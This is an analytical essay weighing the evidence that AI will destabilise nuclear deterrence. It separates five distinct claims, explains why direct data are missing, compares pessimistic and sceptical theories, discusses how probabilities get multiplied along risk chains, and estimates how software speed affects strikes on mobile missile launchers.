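# How strong the evidence is that AI will destabilise nuclear deterrence, and how to weigh expert warnings

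## The claims, the terms and the missing data

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by credibly threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and deterrence between them depends heavily on information about where the other side keeps its missiles, whether it has launched any, and what it intends by moving its bombers. Artificial intelligence (AI) can process information quickly, so strategists began asking some years ago how it would affect deterrence, and most of their answers have been pessimistic.

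Many of these warnings are also confident. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration from a July meeting at the Vatican, describes the danger in the present tense but gives no example. It states that in a crisis, AI that forms part of a nuclear system "leaves little time for, or even replaces, human judgement". In *AI for peace*, an article about the meeting for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) summed up the warning as an "AI-nuke nexus" that is rapidly eroding human control. Two months later, Daryl Kimball wrote in an Arms Control Association editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), that AI-enabled warfare "will compress the time available for meaningful human judgment".

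Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, was much more sceptical about how much anyone knows. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026), he wrote that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment", and that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one". Because that evidence is missing, he offered a theory of how trust in new technology rises and falls.

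Sometimes the same person both warns about AI and expresses uncertainty about the danger. Robin Geiss, who heads the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, told reporters in October 2026 that the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow, "including in the nuclear domain". At the same press conference, according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, he said it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

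The warnings may still be right. People who want governments to act seldom begin by listing what is unknown. But to judge how likely the danger is, a reader needs to know exactly what the experts are claiming and what they base it on.

### How deterrence works, and where software enters

A threat of retaliation deters only if the attacker believes the victim could carry it out. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons that survive a first attack. States maintain it largely by making their weapons hard to find, putting some on submarines and moving land-based missiles around on heavy vehicles. A counterforce strike threatens this capability because it aims to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be launched.

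Strategic stability is a situation in which no side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis, because each trusts its own second strike and would gain little by going first. Horowitz points out that war is still possible under these conditions, but only if somebody deliberately chooses it. Stability also depends on belief, because a government that wrongly thinks its submarines have become detectable has the same reason to strike early as one whose submarines really have.

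Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the people and systems that warn of attack, advise leaders and carry launch orders. Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology divides command and control into five functions in a paper printed with the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Situation monitoring ranges from missile warning to general political intelligence. Decision-making used aids long before AI, and the American president has the Black Book, a binder of reference material. Planning deals with targets and routes, while force management covers maintenance and logistics. Force direction sends out the orders by landline or radio. One reason to distrust the phrase "AI in NC3" is that it covers both AI that predicts when a pump will fail and AI that recommends a target.

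Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects and assesses a possible missile attack. American satellites pick up infrared radiation from a launch, and ground radars look for the missile itself. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describe the American rule that two such independent sensing methods must confirm an attack. Much of the processing is already automated. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the present American systems semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data. Machines have therefore been part of nuclear warning for decades, and the open question is what further work they will take over.

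A decision-support system sorts information or suggests options to a person who decides. It may contain a language model, an AI system trained on text that answers in text, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. "Human in the loop" is a rule that a person must take or approve the decision in question, but it is unclear what satisfies it. Depp and Scharre ask whether a person could meet the American version of the rule by handing the president an algorithm's recommendation to launch, or would have to understand the data and form a judgment first. Automation bias, which is reliance on a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, can make the rule ineffective even when everyone follows it.

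### Five claims that need separate evidence

"AI will destabilise deterrence" can mean at least five things.

1. A state hands launch decisions to a machine. The usual precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that reportedly watches for signs of a nuclear attack and waits for word from senior commanders. On Depp and Scharre's account, if no word comes, it passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer, so even here a person remains at the end. Long explains why a government might go further: a leader who fears being killed in a first strike, and who trusts neither his generals nor any successor, could be tempted by an AI copy of his own judgment. Confirmation would take documents, inspection or insider testimony showing that some system, once on, can issue a valid launch order that nobody has the power to refuse. Whether such a system makes war more likely is a further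 question. Its builders would reply that a guaranteed retaliation lets leaders wait.

2. AI in early warning produces or passes on a false alarm. The software might take something harmless for a missile, or it might accept a faulty sensor reading and present it with a confidence that the staff do not challenge. Its designers would have to train it partly on simulated attacks, since no archive of real ones exists, and an enemy might feed it deceptive signals. The opposite effect is also possible. Agahi mentions software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, and Long thinks the added risk of an AI false alarm modest beside the risk in the existing system. To settle it, one would need the logs: how many false alarms occurred before and after the AI arrived, how far up the chain each one travelled, and how the old system would have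 done on the same inputs. One spectacular failure would show that AI can cause a false alarm, which few people doubt, and would leave open whether it causes more of them.

3. AI exposes submarines and mobile missiles. Drones and seabed sensors gather the data, software combines them, and forces that used to be hidden become targets. The observation that would confirm this is demanding. Somebody would have to follow nearly all of an adversary's hidden weapons at once, for long enough to strike them, while the adversary was trying to prevent it. Knowing where a launcher was a while ago does not help much, because, as Horowitz notes, it will have moved by the time a weapon arrives. There is a cheaper route to instability, though. If a government merely came to believe that its forces were exposed, it might disperse them early or prepare to fire on warning, and outsiders could observe some of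 that.

4. Faster war leaves leaders too little time. This one requires no AI in any nuclear system. Conventional forces that fight at machine speed could make a government fear losing its leadership or its weapons before it can think, and it might respond by planning to launch on warning or by giving commanders authority in advance. The relevant evidence would be timings from crises or realistic exercises: how long leaders had between the first report and the decision with AI and without it, and whether the lost minutes changed what they decided. Changes in launch doctrine with a stated reason would also count. Here too the effect could run the other way, since quicker detection might hand minutes back to the people deciding. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, makes that case.

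5. AI advisers push leaders towards escalation. Long describes a series of small steps: the Black Book on a tablet, then the same material with links to databases, then an interface that guesses what the president wants to know, then one that recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. He judges that each step probably adds risk. Confirmation would begin with comparable decision-makers facing the same crisis with an AI adviser, with a human adviser and with neither, and would end with evidence that leaders in a real crisis consulted such a system and followed it. The human comparison is essential. In 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes on Cuba and an invasion, with no software to prompt them.

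These claims can be true or false independently. For example, a working treaty against machine launch would not make submarines any harder to detect. Yet Kimball's Arms Control Association editorial covers shortened decision time, machine-generated options, automation bias and autonomous weapons that attack nuclear sites within two paragraphs, and draws a single conclusion from all of them. The sixty-odd specialists at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 reached no common view on whether AI would make the nuclear domain safer or more dangerous. Their discussion did produce a rule that the function, the system and the human role should be specified before the risk is judged.

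Even proving one claim would not show that nuclear war had become more likely overall. AI could shorten the time available for decisions but also reduce the number of false alarms. The combined effect depends on the size of each change, which nobody can currently estimate.

### Why there are no direct data

The first reason for the missing data is that no nuclear war between nuclear-armed states has occurred, although at least two such states have faced each other for the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable cases, and here the count is zero. Even if the yearly chance of war had been a constant 3.8%, with each year independent of the others, there would be about a one in twenty chance of 77 years without a nuclear war. The record therefore makes a yearly chance of 10% very hard to believe, but it can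 hardly distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Almost all of it also predates modern AI. Data on nuclear crises short of war are scarce too, and Messmer observes that this makes a system trained on other crises more likely to misread a nuclear one.

Secrecy is the second reason data are missing. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports that firms bidding for one Pentagon warning project must be able to assign staff with Top Secret clearances. The Federation of American Scientists expects many of the relevant systems to be classified or cut off from outside networks. Counting the hardware would not solve this because, as Horowitz says, the degree of autonomy in a system is not directly observable. The same radar may send its data to a person or a program. Some forty years on, analysts still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed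 it. Militaries have reasons to hide both systems that fail and systems that work, so the few facts that leak are a poor sample. Commentary fills the gap, including Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, an alarmed opinion piece which acknowledges that the main military AI contracts are secret and that its author has to draw inferences from "often speculative media reports".

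The third reason is that adoption is at an early stage, though the evidence on this is mixed. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a notice with a deadline of 24 September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asks companies for AI tools that would combine video, radar, satellite images and classified reports into a picture of space and missile threats, ideally within two seconds of the data's arrival. This suggests that the Pentagon does not yet have such tools in the form it wants. (The notice covers space and missile threats in general, and any resulting tools may never be used for nuclear warning.) But the plans are ambitious. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reported that the alerts should serve "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person supervises and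 can step in, while in an automated workflow the software may act on the alert without waiting for anyone.

By contrast, the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Long gives the example of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, where machine learning does much of the first sorting of satellite images used in American targeting, including nuclear targeting. Both accounts can be true if AI is established in supporting roles but still rare where people assess an attack and decide on a response. That is probably the right reading of the public record, though outsiders cannot check how far into the nuclear system AI extends.

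### What "speculative" means

A claim is speculative if nobody has observed or tested its decisive steps, though it may still be true. On the public evidence, all five claims are speculative, and so are the reassurances. One reassurance, that generals will be too cautious to trust an unreliable algorithm, is a prediction about how institutions behave under pressure, and nobody has seen it tested in a nuclear crisis involving AI.

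A claim can be possible, plausible or probable. It is possible if nothing known rules it out, which is a very low bar. It is plausible if there is a mechanism whose steps resemble things that have happened: people have trusted faulty automation, and warning systems have raised false alarms. It is probable if it is more likely than not. Showing this takes evidence of how often such things happen, which a mechanism alone does not provide. Detailed scenarios mislead because each added detail makes them more vivid but less likely. A chain of five steps, each with a 70% chance once the one before it has happened, has about a one in six chance of being completed. Even a far lower chance of nuclear war would be alarming, so a scenario that is not probable is not necessarily safe.

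An untested claim is one that nobody has checked yet. An unfounded claim has neither evidence nor a sound argument behind it. An unfalsifiable claim is compatible with anything that could happen. The claim that AI exposes submarines is untested in public, but there are serious arguments on both sides and a navy could test it. The Arms Control Association editorial's claim that AI "will introduce new uncertainties" into deterrence is close to unfalsifiable, since it is hard to imagine a future in which nobody could point to a new uncertainty. Naming a system, a quantity and a date would make it testable. Secrecy puts some claims in between, because a few officials could check them now but the public may never be able to.

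The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change a person's mind. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is 2% if AI has doubled the risk and 1% if it has made no difference. The probability of ten years without nuclear war is then about 82% in the first case (0.98 to the tenth power) and about 90% in the second. The ratio is 0.82 divided by 0.90, or roughly 0.9. After ten such years, someone who started at even odds would multiply them by 0.9, lowering the probability that AI has doubled the risk from 50% to about 47%.

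Observers would learn almost nothing from waiting ten years, and both camps would keep their views. A finding four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, perhaps from an inspector with access to the warning logs, would immediately raise a person's confidence in the claim from 50% to 80%. An open letter that its signatories would have written whether or not the claim was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's confidence.

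Without direct data, people argue from several kinds of indirect evidence. Theorists work out what rational or fallible governments would do if AI changed their options. Technical models are used to estimate whether sensors and software could find a submarine or a missile launcher. Past accidents, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, show how crews have handled bad warnings from older machines. In experiments and wargames, researchers give people an AI's advice and record what they choose, while in simulations language models play the leaders. The difficulty with both is external validity, which is how far the results hold in the real setting. State behaviour, meaning what governments declare, buy and deploy, is evidence about the real systems, but only part of it is public. Experts combine all this evidence into probabilities, which are only as reliable as the experts' calibration, or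 how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events occur.

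## Arguments from theory, and why they point both ways

Nuclear strategists have long had little data. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Leo Keay writes that the field has relied for decades on a small number of historical crises, theoretical models and limited war games. Strategists therefore reason from motives, which has produced one serious argument that AI will make deterrence less stable and another that it will not.

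### The case for instability

Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) set out a version of the pessimistic argument that later authors still cite. It drew on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held in May and June 2017 with 16, 19 and 15 participants. Nuclear specialists, AI researchers and some officials discussed how AI might strengthen or weaken the nuclear balance by 2040.

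Geist and Lohn set two possible futures aside. If AI progress stalled, little would change, and if it led to a superintelligence far beyond human abilities, nuclear policy would become a minor detail. Their argument concerns the range in between, where AI can do a great deal but still makes mistakes. For hidden weapons, it comes down to five premises:

1. Each side refrains from striking first because it expects enough of the other side's weapons to survive and retaliate.
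2. AI will make hidden weapons easier to find, or rivals will believe that it has.
3. A government cannot be sure what its rival's software can do or what its rival intends, so it plans for the worst.
4. A government that fears losing its weapons will build more of them, prepare to launch them while an attack is under way, or strike first.
5. Such preparations make a crisis more likely to end in nuclear war.

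If all five are true, AI makes nuclear war more likely even if it never finds a submarine. Geist and Lohn thought that locating and hitting every launcher would remain extremely difficult, but they suggested that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works, because it adds to uncertainty.

Their best example for the fourth premise is Russia, which once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap the large silo-based ones it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Its leaders then seem to have grown anxious about American threats to the mobile missiles, and Russia invested in a new large silo missile, the Sarmat, which would probably be useful only if launched while Russia was under attack. This is reasonable evidence that a feared capability can change a country's forces. However, AI was at most one of several American technologies that worried Russian planners, and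 their fear led them to buy weapons, not to fire them.

Geist and Lohn made a similar argument about AI advisers. Once leaders have seen AI win at war games, they may trust its suggestions as much as a human adviser's, although success at games is little evidence that it would give good advice in a nuclear war. An enemy could hack the adviser, corrupt the data used to train it, or move forces in a pattern chosen to mislead it. An enemy that believed it had found such a pattern might risk a first strike, expecting no retaliation. Lohn and Geist (2018) also argue in a short commentary, *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling any weapons.

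The workshop participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly damage strategic stability, but they disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn described three camps. "Complacents" thought the data too poor and the problems too hard for even advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought that algorithms that barely worked would frighten rivals and could fail if used. "Subversionists" thought AI would be easy to fool, which could strengthen or weaken stability. A state that trusts its decoys to mislead the enemy's tracking software can stop worrying about its launchers, but one that expects to mislead the enemy's warning software has a new reason to attack.

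This agreement is hard to weigh. The danger could be more credible because participants reached it by several different routes, or they could have shared a general unease and given different reasons for it. Geist and Lohn acknowledged that the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have had too few Complacents.

Later papers have mostly added further routes to instability. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how small autonomous drones could do serious damage without obviously crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim feels compelled to respond with force. It also points out that a race to build powerful AI would leave less time to negotiate limits. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises 2023 work by the scholar James Johnson, who argued that leaders would struggle to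 send each other careful signals if opaque machine reasoning shaped their behaviour.

Shanahan (2025), an American general, was more concerned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* about software outside the nuclear system. An error in an ordinary intelligence program could spread through connected networks and affect a nuclear decision without the leader knowing that AI was involved. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, adds that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence, and that Russian thinking makes more use of coercive signals and early escalation. A system built on one side's assumptions could therefore misread the other side even when it works as designed.

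These authors differ in how sure they are. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center states that "every structural trend" in military AI is moving in a dangerous direction. Shanahan also thinks the risks probably outweigh the benefits, but he wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures.

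### The case against

The sceptical argument, which Horowitz presents alongside the pessimistic one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, starts from what militaries want. Leaders dislike limiting their own options in a conflict, and a machine that could launch by itself would take the most important choice away from them. Officers also want equipment that works, and the difficulty of proving that AI systems are reliable has already slowed their adoption in the American military. Commanders would be least willing to lower that standard for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the alarming scenarios require a human leader to turn to an AI in the first place, and that the use of nuclear weapons will always be a political decision.

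AI might also reduce the risk. Quicker detection could give a leader more time to deliberate, which makes it more likely that a false alarm will be exposed. Geist and Lohn explain that a state that wants its retaliation to be certain has an incentive to launch while under attack, but launching quickly leaves it more exposed to a malfunction in its warning system. More reliable warning would ease that trade-off. Messmer adds that AI could help inspectors verify treaties.

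Horowitz observes that tired, angry or undertrained humans already make errors that cost lives in war, and software might prevent some of them. Geist and Lohn think a proven AI adviser could also help leaders avoid errors. In their most optimistic scenario, a state would share its adviser's algorithm with the enemy, so that both sides knew which actions would lead the adviser to recommend escalation. They acknowledge the drawback that the enemy could then do anything short of those actions.

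Horowitz suggests that even uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers might have a benefit, because a state with few weapons might trust its second strike more if some of them could stay at sea or in the air for months. He claims that most countries will not want to give up that much control, but admits that Russia's apparent interest in such weapons is a large exception.

A few people go much further. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz, recounts Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 argument that hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave so little time to respond that the United States might need an AI-based system to retaliate automatically. Pessimists start from the same shortage of time but conclude that machines should be kept out of the decision.

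Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stability", which covers several conditions that can conflict. Geist and Lohn distinguish first-strike stability, when no state can attack out of the blue without expecting devastating retaliation, from crisis stability, when leaders already in a confrontation can keep it from escalating. Large automatic retaliation is ideal for discouraging a surprise attack. But it is extremely dangerous in a crisis, when forces are moving and signals are easy to misread, so whether the same system is stabilising can change within a week.

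### What each side has to assume

The pessimists assume that fear leads to dangerous behaviour. But a government worried about its missile launchers could build decoys, change its patrol routes or send more submarines to sea, and none of these would bring it closer to launching. RAND's participants suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in AI Frontiers, argues in reply that a country with weaker AI could not build its countermeasures quickly enough. The argument about hidden weapons therefore depends heavily on which side adapts faster, and pessimists often leave their assumption about this unstated.

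The sceptics assume that militaries get what they want. Horowitz raises the best objection himself, which is that armed forces know their computer networks are vulnerable, yet the networks stay vulnerable. He replies that a hackable network works well until somebody hacks it, whereas an algorithm may fail just because its training data were inadequate, so a military has more reason not to deploy it. But this argument only works if the military can foresee the failure. Nobody can test early-warning software on a real nuclear attack, so it could pass every available test and still fail in the first situation the tests didn't cover.

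The argument about extra time also depends on leaders using that time to think. A government might instead use faster warning to adopt a plan that requires a faster launch. Geist and Lohn note that better prediction could also create risk, because an aggressor that believed it could foresee escalation might take chances that uncertainty would otherwise have discouraged. They also describe a "virtuous cycle" in which better intelligence reassures everyone and allows smaller arsenals, but this would require all sides to have equally good intelligence, benign intentions and well-founded confidence in their systems.

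Zatsepina examines several such benefits and finds that they depend on ideal conditions, including transparent algorithms and mutual trust. She concludes that the "weight of evidence" points towards destabilisation. Her criticism of the optimists is fair, but her conclusion is too strong. She says that much of the discussion is conceptual, so she has mostly weighed arguments rather than evidence. The destabilising scenarios also depend on demanding conditions, such as a frightened government, a system fielded too early and a crisis at the wrong moment.

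Two further assumptions often go unstated. One concerns normal accident theory, which holds that failures are inevitable in systems whose parts are complex and tightly linked. Horowitz points out that someone who thinks the world survived the Cold War mostly by luck will regard almost any additional software as dangerous, while someone who credits planning and training will think the danger manageable. The other assumption concerns the speed of AI progress. For accidents, Horowitz thinks both slow and fast progress could be fairly safe, because militaries would reject a poor system and a good one would seldom fail. The greatest danger comes from a system that works well enough for militaries to buy but is not yet reliable enough to trust. For surveillance, slower progress is safer. Two people who agree about how fast AI will improve can therefore disagree about whether that speed is safe,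 depending on which risk they are considering.

### Overconfidence, a trust gap, then calibration

Horowitz suggests that each of the two arguments may be right at a different time. His three-stage model compares how effective people think a technology is with how effective it actually is.

At first, people expect more from a technology than it can deliver, and Horowitz compares the result to drivers who follow a phone's map off a bridge. If a military fields a system at this point, its staff are prone to automation bias and may stop looking for errors. Some hyped technologies are harmless because they disappoint everyone before any military adopts them. Horowitz sees the greatest threat to strategic stability in those that are fielded while people still trust them too much, because a warning officer may accept a false alarm or a government may overrate its ability to track enemy missiles.

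People then expect too little of the technology, because accidents and disappointments have damaged its reputation even as it keeps improving. Horowitz gives the example of the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature. This probably hurt their army's performance. In nuclear warning, this "trust gap" could let through a false alarm that good software would have caught, because nobody had installed the software or because operators ignored its output.

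Finally, experience brings people's trust in a system into line with its performance, a stage Horowitz calls calibration. (Forecasters use the word more narrowly, for probabilities that match how often events occur.) Training can help people reach this stage sooner, and those who grow up using algorithms may reach it more easily.

He acknowledges that some products, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a cycle of hype, and that an early accident can turn an organisation against a technology altogether. He also notes that a little distrust can be useful, since an officer who trusts a good missile detector slightly less than it deserves is protected when it fails.

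Participants in the RAND workshops similarly agreed that the riskiest period would come immediately after AI made something new possible, and that the risk should then decline as systems improved and people learned the systems' limits. This supports Horowitz somewhat, but not independently, because he cites the RAND paper.

The model has two weaknesses when applied to nuclear warning. First, calibration depends on feedback, and while a driver soon finds out that the map was wrong, a warning officer may serve for thirty years without seeing a real attack. Staff can learn how often the software raises false alarms, but they can estimate how often it would miss an attack only from simulations. Second, the software changes. If a new version replaces the old one every year or two, staff may carry over trust they formed with a different system, and the first stage could begin again each time. Horowitz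 describes his curve as notional and puts no dates on it, so a government cannot use it to work out which stage it is in.

### A prediction that evidence could refute

Horowitz also predicts that, other things being equal, the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A secure state gains little from a faster but less reliable system, while an insecure one may accept the unreliability because it fears its weapons will be destroyed before it can retaliate. He thinks this may help explain why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions, and he expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

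Horowitz's prediction would be wrong if, across the nine nuclear-armed states, the most secure took the greatest risks. A single case would also count against it, such as the United States letting software declare that an attack was under way without any human check while Pakistan and North Korea kept people in charge of interpreting the data. A fair test would require ranking the states by their confidence before looking at what they did with AI. Otherwise a defender of the theory could explain away any reckless state by claiming it was secretly insecure.

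Russia has a very large arsenal but is still interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes this to its conventional inferiority to the United States, which makes it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. He may be right, but each extra explanation allows the theory to fit more outcomes. He also suggests that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so risky behaviour there would not show whether insecurity or distrust was the cause.

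A cleaner test would follow one country over time. If it made its forces much harder to destroy while keeping the same kind of government, it should become less willing to adopt risky AI. Secrecy would make this difficult to observe. Horowitz also expects insecure states to be less willing to sign agreements that keep humans in control of launch decisions, which is easier to check because signatures are public.

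### Why multiplying the steps does not settle it

One way to turn a theory into a number is to multiply the probabilities of its steps. Here is an illustrative chain, with invented figures, for a war caused by an AI false alarm:

1. A state gives AI an important role in early warning.
2. During a crisis, the AI reports an attack that is not happening.
3. The staff pass the report on as genuine.
4. The leader believes it.
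5. The leader launches nuclear weapons.

Suppose one analyst assigns each of the five steps a probability of 0.1, given that the previous steps have happened. The whole chain then has a probability of one in 100,000. A second analyst who assigns each step 0.5 gets one in 32, and would treat as an emergency a danger that the first would consider hardly worth discussing.

The two analysts differ by a factor of five at each of the five steps, so their final answers differ by a factor of about 3,000 (5^5 = 3,125). Even if their estimates were 0.4 and 0.5 at every step, one final answer would be about three times the other. Neither analyst can easily show that the other is wrong, because nobody has observed these steps with a modern AI system in a nuclear crisis.

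A good objection to reading much into the low figure is that the steps are probably correlated, and people often estimate each one as if it stood alone. A government that rushes AI into its warning system may also train its staff badly and have a leader who is impressed by machines. If the first step has a probability of 0.1 but each later step has a probability of 0.5 once the earlier ones have happened, the result is 0.00625, which is 625 times the first analyst's answer. Correlation can also lower the risk, since a false alarm in peacetime might make everybody more suspicious of the next one.

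A related objection is that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to one, so every extra step lowers the final estimate. *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination in 2016. By late March, prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance, which implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Many people would have thought those figures overconfident without seeing the market price.

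In the invented chain, a sceptic could split the step "the staff pass the report on" into three, with a different officer who must be fooled at each. If each officer has a 0.5 chance of being fooled, multiplying those chances cuts the probability of the original step from 0.5 to 0.125. But if all three are looking at the same convincing screen, the real probability may still be close to 0.5.

Yudkowsky was mainly criticising an article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". He cited a page by Jeff Kaufman as a far worse example. Kaufman had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. According to a reply printed with *The multiple stage fallacy*, Kaufman's probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agrees that people can misuse the technique.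 Multiplying the probabilities is valid, and the errors come from the numbers people put in.

Pessimists also reply that there are many pathways to war and only one has to happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue the same way about AI catastrophes in general, saying that several independent risks make it more likely that at least one occurs. This is correct, but it can be abused in the opposite direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains. Ten independent pathways at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one happens. If the true figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%. People hesitate to write down very small numbers, so a long list of dangers can make almost anything look likely. Extra pathways also cannot close the gap between the two analysts, because five pathways as improbable as the first analyst's chain would together have a chance of at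 most one in 20,000.

The reasoning behind a very low answer may also be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Even a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed can matter far more than the stated figure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first analyst's chain leaves out something important, and that the true risk is 1% if it does. The overall estimate then rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000, and almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of error.

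Dividing a danger into steps can still be useful. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) studied how false alarms mistaken for real attacks could lead to war between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident. A RAND paper on inadvertent war used simpler fault trees to map pathways and the conditions they depend on. Barrett and colleagues could at least draw on public information about warning systems and past near misses. In a fault tree for AI, most of the entries would be guesses, but the diagram would still show which guesses mattered.

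### What theory can establish

Theory can show that something is possible and under what conditions. The instability argument shows that AI could be dangerous even if a human decides whether to launch, because rivals may react to what they think the software can do. Faster machines need not make leaders hastier, however, as the sceptical argument shows. Together, the arguments suggest examining whether states field systems before they understand them, whether rivals can adapt in time, and what governments do with any minutes they gain.

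Theory cannot establish the probability of war, or even the direction of AI's overall effect. A leader would be worse off if AI gave three extra minutes of warning while fear of a fast conventional defeat took away five, and better off if the numbers were reversed. Reasoning about motives cannot show which numbers are right. Geist and Lohn ended their paper by admitting that "we cannot predict which—if any—of these scenarios will come to pass", and Horowitz, eight years later, still found logical arguments on both sides. Some of the missing numbers depend on the psychology of leaders in a crisis that may never happen. Others, such as how far away a sensor can detect a submarine, depend on physics, and researchers can measure those now.

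## Technical estimates of whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces

To destroy a hidden nuclear weapon, an attacker has to detect an object, identify it as the weapon, keep track of it, pass its position to a missile or an aircraft, and hit it before it moves too far. A disarming strike requires doing all of this to nearly every hidden weapon at about the same time. AI helps a lot with some of these steps and hardly at all with others.

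| Step | What AI can improve | What software alone cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picking a faint signal out of a noisy recording | Whether a sensor was near enough to record it |
| Identify | Comparing an image or sound with known examples | How good the enemy's decoys are |
| Track | Linking sightings from different sensors | Gaps in satellite coverage, battery life of drones |
| Pass on the position | Sorting reports and sending the urgent ones first | Slow, short-range communication under water |
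| Strike | Choosing where to aim, steering in flight | Distance to the target and speed of the weapon |

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed most of these steps in a March 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Winter-Levy thought AI was well suited to finding mobile missile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are pictures to train the software on.

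### How far a launcher can drive

Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile launcher, a large truck that carries a nuclear missile, and then passes out of view. If the launcher drives at speed v for the time t between the photograph and the explosion of an incoming warhead, it can be anywhere within a circle of radius vt. That time includes analysing the image, giving the order to fire and the missile's flight. If a warhead destroys any launcher within a radius R, covering the circle takes roughly (vt/R)² warheads, and somewhat more in practice because round blast areas have to overlap to leave no gaps.

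Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead can destroy it from up to 4 kilometres away. If analysts need an hour to spot the launcher in an image and the missile flies for ten minutes, the launcher can be up to 47 kilometres from where it was photographed, and the attacker needs about 136 warheads to cover that area. Fifty launchers would take 6,800, which is more than any country owns. If software cut the hour to one minute, the launcher could travel only about 7 kilometres, and the attacker would need three or four warheads per launcher, or about 170 for all fifty.

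That is a huge improvement, and it is the best argument for taking AI seriously here. But speeding up analysis further would add little, because even with instant analysis the warheads would take ten minutes to arrive and the attacker would need about three per launcher.

Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model that gives numbers of the same order. It accounts for limits on sensing and image processing and for the speed and kill radius of each weapon. With a ten-minute flight, it takes three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads to cover one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough, and even conventional weapons might work if they were only a few minutes' flight away.

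The attacker therefore gains most from moving its weapons closer, but the defender may be able to see this. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree not to base such weapons within a certain distance of each other's launchers. A large fleet of small drones would be harder to monitor than a missile base. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the US National Security Council, describes a similar arrangement, in which conventional weapons already loiter in the region and can strike soon after an order.

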